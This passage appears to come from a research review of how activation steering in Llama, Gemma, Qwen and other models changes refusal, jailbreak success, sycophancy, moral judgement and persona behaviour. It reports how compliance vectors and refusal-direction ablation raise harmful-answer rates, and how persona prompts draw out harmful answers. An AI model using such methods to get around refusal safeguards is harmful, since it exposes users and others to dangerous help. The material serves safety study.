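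| Model | Vector | Intended effect | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Compliance | False refusals 9 → 6 | 0 → 16 | 77 → 94.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Compliance | False refusals 2 → 0 | 2 → 38.5 | 71 → 81.25 |
| Gemma-7B-it | Compliance | False refusals 18 → 1 | 3.25 → 25.5 | 71 → 93.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | JSON | Valid JSON 61 → 74 | 0 → 11.5 | 77 → 88.75 |
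| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | JSON | Valid JSON 63 → 69 | 2 → 20 | 71 → 79.5 |
| Gemma-7B-it | JSON | Valid JSON 69 → 81 | 3.25 → 15.5 | 71 → 90.25 |

Compliance steering prevented only two refusals when Llama-3 was given 100 harmless requests, but it produced 146 more harmful answers to 400 harmful requests.

Rates above 80%, the figure given in the abstract, occurred in the table only under the jailbreak, which already succeeded 71% to 77% of the time without steering. Steering added between 8.5 and 22.5 points, but even these gains are uncertain. In a separate comparison with a vector designed to spare refusal, the paper gives 93% for Llama-3 under the jailbreak with compliance steering, compared with 81.25% in the table above. This difference, which may come from a different sample of requests, is larger than the 10 points that steering added for Llama-3 in the table. The paper's text also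 mentions success rates of up to 99%, but no rate in its tables exceeds 94.25%.

The follow-up tests are weaker still. Xiong and colleagues tried two other jailbreaks on Llama-2, with 50 requests each. Compliance steering raised the successes of one from 5 to 10. Even if 5 requests switched from refusal to compliance and none switched back, chance would give a result that lopsided about 6% of the time, which is how often five flips of a fair coin all land the same way. JSON steering raised the same attack from 5 successes to 7 and the other from 10 to 13, which could easily be chance. The main JSON result on plain requests is much firmer, since Llama-2 went from no harmful answers in 400 to 46.

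### JSON steering as the better test

The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so it suppresses refusal by design. The researchers wanted it to suppress refusal only for harmless requests, but the data they built it from included no harmful ones, so nothing in its construction separates the two. Its effect on harmful requests shows that it is not selective. This is useful for developers to know, but it is weak evidence about whether an unrelated intervention would weaken refusal.

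A JSON vector isn't built to suppress refusal, so its side effect on refusal is more informative. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the test, though. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, JSON steering lowered refusal from 90% to 86% in Llama-2, from 86% to 83% in Llama-3 and from 90% to 85% in Gemma, as scored by a language model trained to judge refusals. With a smaller classifier, the drops were 10, 2 and 15 points for the same three models. Even without steering, Llama-3's refusal rate was 86% by the first measure and 25% by the second. Refusal fell in all six comparisons, but the drop ranged from slight to serious.

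General damage to the model could account for some of the increase in attack success. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors raised compliance by up to 13 points, while Xiong and colleagues' JSON steering raised attack success on plain requests by 11.5, 18 and 12.25 points. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and vector sizes differ, and Xiong and colleagues didn't test random vectors themselves. They also didn't test harmful prompts with a written request for JSON added. If the written request alone produced as many harmful answers, the format would be responsible rather than the intervention on hidden states.

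Their main evidence for the first-token explanation is the KL divergence between the original and steered models, measured at each token in Llama-3 and Gemma. As the explanation predicts, the divergence for both vectors was largest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly settled at a lower level.

However, the measurement would probably look similar under other explanations. The researchers compared the models' predictions along 125 harmful answers written by a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rather than along the steered models' own answers. Qi's experiments showed that after a few harmful tokens, the original chat model also predicts more of the same, so the two models' predictions are similar whatever the vector is doing to the activations. A model also has the most options at the start of an answer, and the divergence peaked there on harmless answers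 too.

A direct test would compare steering the model only while it reads the prompt, only during the first few tokens of the answer, and only afterwards. If refusal depends on the opening, steering the first few tokens should do nearly all the harm. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) ran part of this test. Steering the prompt tokens alone produced most of the change in refusal, and steering the answer tokens added a smaller amount. This fits the idea that refusal is largely settled before the answer starts. But diffusion language models fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, so they have no first token in the same sense, and the result may not apply to Llama or Gemma.

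Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful requests more like harmless ones. They plotted activations from layer 30 using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions, and drew a line between the harmful and harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%.

This is weak evidence. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, but it distorts larger distances, so a point's position relative to a line in the plot is a poor indicator of its position in the full space. The researchers call the plot qualitative and the line illustrative. The percentages also don't match the models' behaviour. The two vectors moved almost equal shares of requests across the line, but Llama-3 answered nearly twice as many plain harmful requests under compliance steering as under JSON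 steering. A stronger test would use the shift given in the paper, α(w·v), where w is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the full space.

A direction w of this kind also needs testing on new prompts. Xiong and colleagues report that a linear classifier separates harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy at every layer. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained similar classifiers on 48 prompts, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and got 100% accuracy on politically sensitive questions. He also got 100% after shuffling the labels, because with so many dimensions and so few prompts, a linear classifier can separate any two groups. Accuracy is informative only on prompts the classifier has not seen, and on those the classifiers trained with shuffled labels did no better than chance.

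### Recognising harm without refusing

A steered model that answers a harmful request may not represent the request as harmful, or it may do so and answer anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers a way to distinguish these cases, because it finds information about harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. When a model wrongly accepted harmful requests, its activations at the last token of the user's instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, they resembled those for requests the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. According to the researchers' post about the work, models refused much less often when the template tokens were removed, so refusal seems to form in the last few tokens before the answer.

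This allows another reading of the t-SNE plot. If the plotted activations come from the end of the template, a harmful request that crosses the line may only have moved from the group of requests the model refuses into the group it accepts. The model could still have represented the request as harmful a few tokens earlier.

In another test, the researchers found evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model answered "No" for harmless requests, such as one about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. In Llama-2 the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

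The "No" is ambiguous, however, because it is both the correct answer and the kind of word a refusal vector makes more likely. In an example from the researchers' slides, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb also produced "No", which taken literally means that the request could not cause harm. The vector more likely pushed the model towards words of refusal, whatever they meant in context, than made it judge bombs safe. Replying to a reader, the researchers accepted that the direction may elicit such words instead of a decision to decline. That fits the first-token account well, but it makes this test a poor measure of what a steered model judges harmful.

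Frank describes the same split as detection and routing. Detection means that the hidden states encode a concept, and routing is the learned process that turns the concept into a refusal, a plain answer or a slanted one. He studied political censorship in nine open models, most of them Chinese. Classifiers trained on five sensitive topics recognised a sixth with at least 93.8% accuracy at the best layer of each of the eight models he tested this way. When he ablated the political direction in four models, three accurately answered questions they had previously evaded, so they already had the facts. The fourth substituted wrong historical events, with a confabulation rate of 72%. Its political direction apparently also encoded factual knowledge, and removing it damaged the model's competence.

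His results also show that counting only refusals can mislead. Across three generations of one model family, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to 0%, while the slant of the answers rose to the top of his scale. If he had measured only refusals, the newest model would have seemed the most open.

A model's activations can indicate harm even while the model is writing a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the activations there. A linear classifier distinguished harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy, including in models that would have kept writing. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar signal in the first 32 tokens of harmful answers to some jailbreak prompts, even when the activations for the prompt had shown little sign of harm. However,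 *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) found that jailbreaks can also suppress internal features on which refusal depends, so recognition of harm isn't always intact.

Even if a model still recognises harm, its values may have drifted, because it could now give harm less weight in everything it does.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested moral judgement as well as refusal. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer publishes its intermediate training stages, he found that the directions for moral content form before any safety training and survive it with a single rotation of about 40 degrees. The refusal direction is mostly new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. Ablating it reduced the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero, while the moral judgement score was 0.73 with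 the ablation and 0.75 without it. This is what we would expect if the ablation moved the threshold for refusing, although the model refused only a quarter of the test requests before the ablation and so had little refusal to lose.

What triggers refusal may differ between models. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests, refusal in OLMo-3 responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, but in Llama-3.1-8B it responded to moral content more broadly. Weakening refusal in a Llama model might therefore also disturb what the model treats as right or wrong. The causal evidence from OLMo-3 comes from only 42 pairs of requests, and for the other models he offers only a consistency check.

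The question is still open for Xiong and colleagues' vectors. Compliance steering reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, as a lower threshold for complying would. The paper gives no false refusal rate for JSON steering, and it doesn't test honesty or moral judgement with either vector. JSON-steered Llama-3 answered 80 of the 400 plain harmful requests. One could test whether it had stopped recognising the harm or only stopped refusing by asking the same steered model which of those 80 requests could cause harm, with answer options that don't resemble a refusal or an acceptance.

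## Side effects on honesty, sycophancy, moral judgement and preferences

A vector that only moves the refusal threshold should leave a model's honesty, moral judgements and preferences unchanged. Testing this requires a much wider range of questions than most refusal research uses. Siu and colleagues compiled one, steered models towards one goal at a time, and measured what else changed.

### Nine kinds of behaviour and five methods

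Their benchmark combines 18 datasets, sorted into nine "perspectives":

| Perspective | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | How often the model answers harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Whether it agrees with toxic statements about groups of people |
| Implicit bias | Whether it relies on stereotypes to answer questions about people |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Whether its answers contradict a text it was given |
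| Extrinsic hallucination | Whether it invents answers to factual questions |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring its developer's products, claiming human traits, and cultivating friendship with the user |
| Reasoning | Accuracy on school-level, expert-level and long-document questions |
| Epistemic integrity | Choosing truths over falsehoods, and rephrasing opinions faithfully |
| Normative judgement | Answers to moral dilemmas, and agreement with left-wing or right-wing opinions |

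The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards five goals: removing refusal, reducing each of the two kinds of bias, and reducing each of the two kinds of hallucination. Removing refusal amounts to a jailbreak, so success at that goal makes a model less safe.

The study compared five methods. DIM takes the difference between the mean activations on prompts with and without the behaviour, and ablates that direction at every layer. ACE uses the same kind of direction but sets the activations' component along it to the average on prompts without the behaviour, rather than to zero. CAA adds its vector only at the tokens after the user's instruction. PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most. LAT extracts a similar direction from the differences between randomly paired activations and adds it at several layers.

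Two formulas summarise the results. If y is a score without steering and y′ the score with it, both between 0 and 1, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

over the datasets for the target behaviour, and

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

over the datasets for everything else. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of a side effect.

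In an invented example, steering raises the attack success rate from 4% to 64% and changes four other scores by −30, −4, 0 and +6 points. Effectiveness is 0.60/0.96, or 0.625. For entanglement, the squares of the four changes, as fractions, are 0.09, 0.0016, 0 and 0.0036. They average 0.0238, and the square root is 0.154, or 15.4 points. Entanglement is larger than the average size of the changes, 10 points, because squaring gives the 30-point drop most of the weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so the 6-point improvement counts as much as a 6-point loss would.

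### Changes in social conduct and moral judgement

The table gives average entanglement in percentage points. It leaves out the political questions, where neither direction counts as harm, so "moral judgement" here means the moral dilemmas alone:

| Affected behaviour | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
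| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Individual results were far more extreme. Social behaviours got worse by up to 76%, and removing refusal reduced scores on the moral dilemmas by up to 26%.

Steering against hallucination or bias barely changed refusal but changed answers to moral dilemmas by several points, so testing refusal alone would have missed this side effect. The refusal tests may understate the effect of steering, though, because they used plain harmful requests, and the unsteered models answered fewer than 5% of them. Li and colleagues' vectors also had modest effects on plain requests, but much larger effects when the requests included a simple jailbreak.

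The averages also include methods that hardly worked. When the researchers chose settings for removing refusal from Llama, DIM reached an attack success rate of 79.5% and ACE 64.5%, while the other three methods stayed below 7%. A vector too weak to affect its target will rarely affect anything else. If DIM and ACE caused nearly all of the 12.9 points of entanglement with social behaviours, the average for those two alone would be about 20.

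Steering improved other behaviours fairly often, but the large side effects were mostly harmful. Of 990 changes, 515 were for the worse, 343 were for the better and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes.

The social results alone can't establish that removing refusal causes value drift. A model can do well on a test of friendship-seeking by declining to play the user's friend, and it may lose that ability along with its other refusals. GPT-4o judged these answers, and its agreement with human raters in earlier work was only fairly good (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Siu and colleagues advise reading the social results as trends.

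Moral dilemmas with fixed answers are better evidence because they give the model little to refuse. Removing refusal severely worsened Llama's answers to these dilemmas and its agreement with toxic statements, but had negligible effects on both in Qwen. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responds to moral content broadly. Llama's refusal direction may carry information that the model also uses to judge right and wrong.

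Some side effects were improvements, however. When refusal was removed, 70% of the squared change in epistemic integrity was improvement, the only case in the study where improvement outweighed harm. Steering improved Llama's moral judgement by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods that achieved this also increased both kinds of bias and made the model invent more facts. If these behaviours all depended on one set of good or bad values, they should have improved or worsened together. The study has no comparison with random directions, so general damage could account for some of the changes.

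### Political answers

Steering against hallucination also changed the models' political answers, with shifts ranging from 25% towards the right to 28% towards the left. Reducing intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, which makes it hard to predict a vector's side effects from what it is meant to do.

The evidence for these shifts is weaker than the evidence for the moral results. Steered Llama gave neither of the two permitted answers to 66.7% of the political questions, and steered Gemma gave neither to 35.1%. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the two answer letters, regardless of what the model would have written. Llama's score is thus based mostly on questions where it would have given neither answer. Gao and colleagues' work on social norms also showed that a vector can seem to change an opinion when it favours particular letters.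 Swapping the letters would show whether that happened here.

Side effects depended on the steering method as well as the goal. Steering Llama against inventing facts also made it more faithful to supplied texts when the method was PCA, but less faithful when it was CAA.

### Filtered, unfiltered and conditional steering

Without the standard filter on KL divergence, steering worked better against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. In Llama, for example, the filter had excluded the PCA settings that were strong enough to work against refusal, so removing the filter raised the best attack success rate from 6.6% to 52.4%.

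Conditional steering, which applies a vector only when a prompt's activations match a stored pattern, avoided much of this trade-off. For refusal, it was about as effective as unfiltered steering, and its entanglement was close to that of the standard setting. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three, with slightly more entanglement. But when it was used to reduce intrinsic hallucination in Llama, the model became more biased and less moral, and it answered some harmful requests. On one of the tests for this goal, a model scores well by following a supplied text even when the text is false, so the vector may have made Llama more deferential in general.

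Conditional steering did worst on bias. Siu and colleagues suggest that steering switched on too often because questions about bias resemble the everyday instructions used to calibrate the condition. This doesn't fit Llama well, because its condition separated stereotype questions from everyday instructions almost perfectly during calibration. The condition may have detected the multiple-choice format, which the stereotype questions share with most of the moral and scientific ones. Steering would then have switched on for those questions too.

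### Why stable reasoning is not enough

When the study steered refusal, hallucination and bias, entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. It didn't test whether steering reasoning affects those behaviours, so it doesn't show that reasoning and values are separate, or that a vector for better reasoning would leave values intact.

Steering along a reasoning direction can change sycophancy much more than steering along a sycophancy direction changes reasoning accuracy. The overlap between the two directions is the same both ways, but the behaviours can differ in how strongly they respond. Suppose that a step of length 1 along the sycophancy direction changes sycophancy by 10 points, that a step of length 1 along the reasoning direction changes accuracy by 1 point, and that the cosine between the directions is 0.5. A step of length 2 along either direction then moves the activation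 by 1 along the other. Such a step along the sycophancy direction therefore changes accuracy by 1 point, while one along the reasoning direction changes sycophancy by 10 points.

Some evidence suggests that steering changes dispositions more readily than knowledge. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and scored the results from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a written instruction scored 87.9. For traits such as deception and sycophancy, steering scored 71.3 and the instruction 69.4. Sycophancy and power-seeking were among the traits where steering had the largest advantage over the instruction. For imitations of public figures, which require knowledge of the person, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for the instruction.

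If that holds generally, a stray component in a reasoning vector could change a disposition more easily than one in a refusal vector could change what a model knows. The comparison is rough, however, because steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. A high score for a bad trait could partly come from broken text.

The reasoning tests were also limited. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, so the study didn't examine the kind of reasoning developers usually want to shorten or improve. On the long-document questions, unsteered Llama scored 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so steering could hardly lower its score. Qwen-2.5-7B did somewhat better at 36.1%, and steering never changed its score by more than 3.3 points.

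### Superposition as a possible explanation

Siu and colleagues suggest that a vector against hallucination changes political answers because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The directions for those features can't all be at right angles to each other. In a plane, for example, three directions can be at most 120 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle is −0.5, so a step of length 1 along one direction moves the activation by −0.5 along each of the other two.

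They present this as a hypothesis that fits their results, but they did not test it. Testing it would require finding the overlapping features behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering vector changes them. Theories about how features are arranged in superposition are based mostly on very small models.

Crowding alone seems too weak to explain the largest effects. The added vectors had a length of at most 3. Random directions in Llama-3.1-8B have a typical cosine of 0.016, so such a vector would move an unrelated feature by only about 0.05. Many tiny shifts could add up, but a more natural explanation for a big side effect is that the targeted behaviour and the affected one have something in common, which could happen even in a model with dimensions to spare. For instance, declining to flatter a user and declining to help with a crime may both depend on the direction that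 DIM ablates.

### Sycophantic agreement, praise and genuine agreement

Related behaviours can still have separate directions. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of sycophancy: agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user extravagantly. They compared both with genuine agreement, which means agreeing with a true claim. In a typical prompt, the user says they believe that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user stated no belief, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

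In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the difference-in-means directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The model seems to represent agreement first and to distinguish true claims from false ones in later layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer.

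Next they added or subtracted each direction and measured all three behaviours. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
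| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise is separate, but much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other, because a single mechanism controlling both would produce much the same results. Half of the users' claims were true, and the unsteered models agreed with nearly all of the true ones and almost none of the false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If one mechanism controlled both, turning it up would make a model accept false claims, but genuine agreement was already near its maximum and could barely rise. Turning it down would make the model reject true claims, but sycophantic agreement was already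 near zero and could barely fall.

Steering separated sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement less cleanly on harder benchmarks, where both behaviours have more room to change. On questions about common misconceptions, the unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other. The ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9, just below the 3 that Vennemeyer and colleagues require elsewhere to call a layer selective.

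They also used conversations in which a user presses a false assumption for five turns. Adding the sycophancy direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, while adding the direction for genuine agreement changed this by only 0.02 turns. The two directions had similar effects on how many times the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more changes).

Each steering vector still changed its target behaviour after the researchers removed everything it shared with the other two behaviours, which is more direct evidence that the three are separate. So a model can become more sycophantic without any change along the directions for praise or genuine agreement. An ordinary sycophancy vector, which still contains those shared components, may be less selective.

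### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They had a model answer a question, then sent it a second message. If the answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the answer was wrong, the message contained a note with evidence for the right one. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

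Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%.

Ma and colleagues then computed a direction for yielding by subtracting the activations before the second message from those after the user's pressure. They computed a direction for updating in the same way, using the activations after the evidence. Across four models and four datasets, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. The neurons that mattered most for the two behaviours also overlapped far more than expected by chance.

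However, both directions compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't. Part of what they share may simply be the effect of receiving another message about the same question. If each vector consists of a shared part of length c and an unrelated part of length s, their cosine is

c² / (c² + s²)

so a cosine of 0.6 requires a shared part only about 1.2 times as long as the unrelated one. Subtracting the effect of a neutral second message would show how much overlap remains.

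The largest trade-offs in the study came from fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset reduced yielding by 32.9 points, but the rate at which the model corrected its mistakes when shown evidence also fell by 53.7 points. Fine-tuning did not always have this side effect. The same kind of training on questions about people and places reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised the correction rate by 9.6.

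The evidence on steering is thin, since it comes from 120 questions in one dataset. The clearest example of a trade-off is Llama-3.2-3B, which initially answered 45 questions correctly and 75 incorrectly. With steering, it gave up five fewer correct answers, so yielding fell by 11.1 points. It also corrected two fewer wrong answers with one wording of the evidence and four fewer with another, so updating fell by 2.7 and 5.3 points.

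They also tried removing from each vector its overlap with the other. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, but one extra corrected answer under each wording counted as an improvement. The best result for Gemma came from an unedited vector, which reduced yielding by 10.3 points and increased updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points. Steering can therefore improve both behaviours at once, but with so few questions it is hard to tell how reliably.

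The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiments, the model could already answer the questions correctly, so agreeing with a true claim never required it to learn anything. Even if correct, their results don't show whether suppressing sycophancy makes a model ignore evidence.

A change in how a model updates its answers could count as a change of competence or of values, as in Shapira and colleagues' experiments. If a vector for shorter reasoning made a model stick to its first answer, the model would look more principled on a test that applied only pressure and less accurate on a test that presented evidence.

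Ma and colleagues presented the same evidence either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion, a comparison that helps a little to separate values from competence. Every model updated less when the evidence was presented as the user's opinion. For Qwen3-8B, the update rate was 40.0%, compared with 53.7% for the reference note. Because the evidence was the same, this gap has more to do with how the model weighs the source than with what it can understand. If steering widened or narrowed the gap, a loss of comprehension would be an unlikely explanation.

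### Favourite colours and other preferences

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) looks for side effects on preferences by checking whether making a model more honest also changes unrelated preferences, such as its favourite colour. The method trains small changes to the weights that write to the residual stream, using 800 pairs of prompts that tell the model to be honest or dishonest. The operator can then adjust the trained change to make the model more or less honest. Clark also tested adding a fixed vector, which is simpler, and giving the model written instructions.

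In the main test, the model had to answer yes or no to 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a private project. Clark added 40 control questions that honesty should not affect, including sums and arbitrary choices such as whether to choose blue over red.

In Gemma-3-1B, steering flipped 29.9% of the answers on dilemmas about honesty, nearly all in the intended direction. It also flipped 47.0% of the answers to the control questions. The same thing happened in most of the other models:

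| Model | Honesty dilemmas flipped (%) | Control questions flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 42.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 29.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 50.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 14.5 | 22.5 |

Of the 15 models and training stages that Clark steered this way, only the smallest, Gemma-3-270M, had fewer flips on the control questions than on the dilemmas. The paper's main comparison doesn't make this obvious because it uses a combined score, on which the method beat ordinary prompting by 6.9 times in Gemma-3-1B.

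An answer can flip after a very small change in probability, though. If a model is 52% likely to choose blue and steering lowers this to 48%, its answer flips. Lowering the chance of an honest answer from 88% to 73% is a much larger change, but it doesn't flip the answer. Clark's combined score therefore gives less weight to flips on questions where the model was nearly undecided.

For OLMo-3-7B-Think, Clark also reported the size of the shifts, measured as the log-odds of one answer against the other. Between the two ends of the steering range, the average score rose by 0.8 for honesty, 1.0 for correct sums and 1.6 for arbitrary preferences. The last shift corresponds to choosing the first option with a probability of about 95% instead of 80%. So preferences moved more than honesty, the trait Clark was trying to change. The control questions asked whether to take the option on offer, so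 a general push towards "yes" could explain much of the shift in preferences without any new liking for blue.

Written instructions had side effects too. Asking Qwen3-4B to be honest or dishonest flipped its answers to 6.6% of the honesty dilemmas and 73.3% of the control questions. Adding a fixed vector to the same model flipped its answers to 12.0% of the dilemmas and 11.1% of the control questions. The vector was far more selective than the instruction, but it still affected the control questions almost as often as the dilemmas. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed vector flipped answers to 3.5% of the dilemmas and 22.8% of the control questions.

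An intervention that changes how a model resolves the dilemmas also affects values other than honesty. In the 145 dilemmas where honesty conflicted with another value, that value was most often self-interest (52 cases), patience (27) or loyalty (18). A model that chooses honesty over loyalty more often has become less loyal in those cases, whether or not the developer wanted that.

Clark's study has only 40 control questions, some of them sums, so it can't show whether steering gave the models new preferences or just made the old ones less stable. A model with a real new preference should keep choosing the same colour when red is listed first, and should choose consistently among three or more colours.

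## Keeping activations within a normal range

A constraint such as capping sets a limit on an activation's component along some direction. It changes only the activations that pass the limit, and moves them just far enough to bring them back to it. If ordinary activations mostly stay within the limit, a constraint should have fewer side effects than adding a vector.

### Caps and floors

Let v be a direction of length 1 and p = v·h the component of an activation h along it. A cap sets an upper limit τ:

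h' = h − max(0, p − τ)v

A floor sets a lower limit:

h' = h + max(0, τ − p)v

With a cap at τ = 2, an activation with p = 5 is 3 over the limit, so the cap subtracts 3v and leaves a component of 2. An activation with p = 1.5 is under the limit, so the cap doesn't change it. Subtracting 3v from every activation would have the same effect on the first, but it would move the second from 1.5 to −1.5, which may be a value the model seldom produces on its own. A floor at 2 would leave the first activation unchanged and raise the second from 1.5 to 2.

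When a cap changes an activation, it has the same side effects as any other addition of that size. If v·r = 0.2, where r is the refusal direction, the activation at 5 shifts by −0.6 along r, as it would under uniform subtraction. The activation at 1.5 doesn't shift. A constraint therefore reduces the number of activations with side effects, but it doesn't change the overlap that causes them. How much this helps depends on which activations lie beyond the limit.

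### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues set such a limit on a model's persona in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make a model answer as another character, including one willing to help with a crime. The researchers looked for the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

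They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every role answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. GPT-4.1-mini picked out the answers that stayed fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one vector per role. They also averaged the activations over answers to the same questions with no role assigned. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is

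a = mean(default answers) − mean(role vectors)

In Qwen, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" towards the other.

Lu and colleagues call their constraint "activation capping", but the formulas above show that it sets a minimum. It raises any activation whose component along the axis is below that minimum and leaves the rest unchanged. To choose the minimum, they measured this component in a sample of 912,000 answers, some default and some in character, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. They had to apply the minimum at several layers at once to get a useful effect, and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

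### Effects on harmful answers and ability

The main test used 1,100 prompts that paired a persona with a harmful question. Without a persona, the three models gave harmful answers to such questions at most 4.5% of the time. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news summary of the study, reports that with a persona, Qwen gave harmful answers 83% of the time and Llama 65%. The floor lowered these rates to 41% and 33%. These drops of about half match the "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's summary, but the paper itself reports a reduction of nearly 60%.

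Lu and colleagues measured ability with IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (school maths) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). At the best setting, the four scores did not fall overall. Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 81% to 83% and Llama's EQ-Bench score from 83.1% to 84.1%, though gains this small could be chance. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing many settings on these same tests, so results might be slightly worse on new prompts.

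The floor seems to do more than make the models refuse. When Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the Assistant end by addition, the models mostly gave harmless answers that still engaged with the question, and refusals rose only slightly. With the floor, Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information, but it suggested ethical alternatives or declined. In another conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening the AI. Qwen replied "You're touching the edges of something real" without the floor, but hedged with it. These are individual conversations, but a change in how readily the model refuses wouldn't explain the last one, since the user asked for nothing that a model would normally refuse.

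General damage is also an unlikely explanation. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors made models comply with harmful requests more often, but here compliance fell while benchmark scores held up. However, the comparison direction used here can't show whether general damage is the cause, because it is too similar to the Assistant Axis. It is the first principal component of the role vectors, and its cosine similarity with the axis is above 0.71 at the middle layer.

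Floors along this direction prevented less harm in both models and reduced ability more, particularly in Qwen. But Lu and colleagues ran this comparison with faster software, which by itself lowered scores by 2% to 3%, so the direction can explain only part of the extra loss in ability. The smaller reduction in harm is better evidence that the exact direction matters.

### Reward hacking in coding tasks

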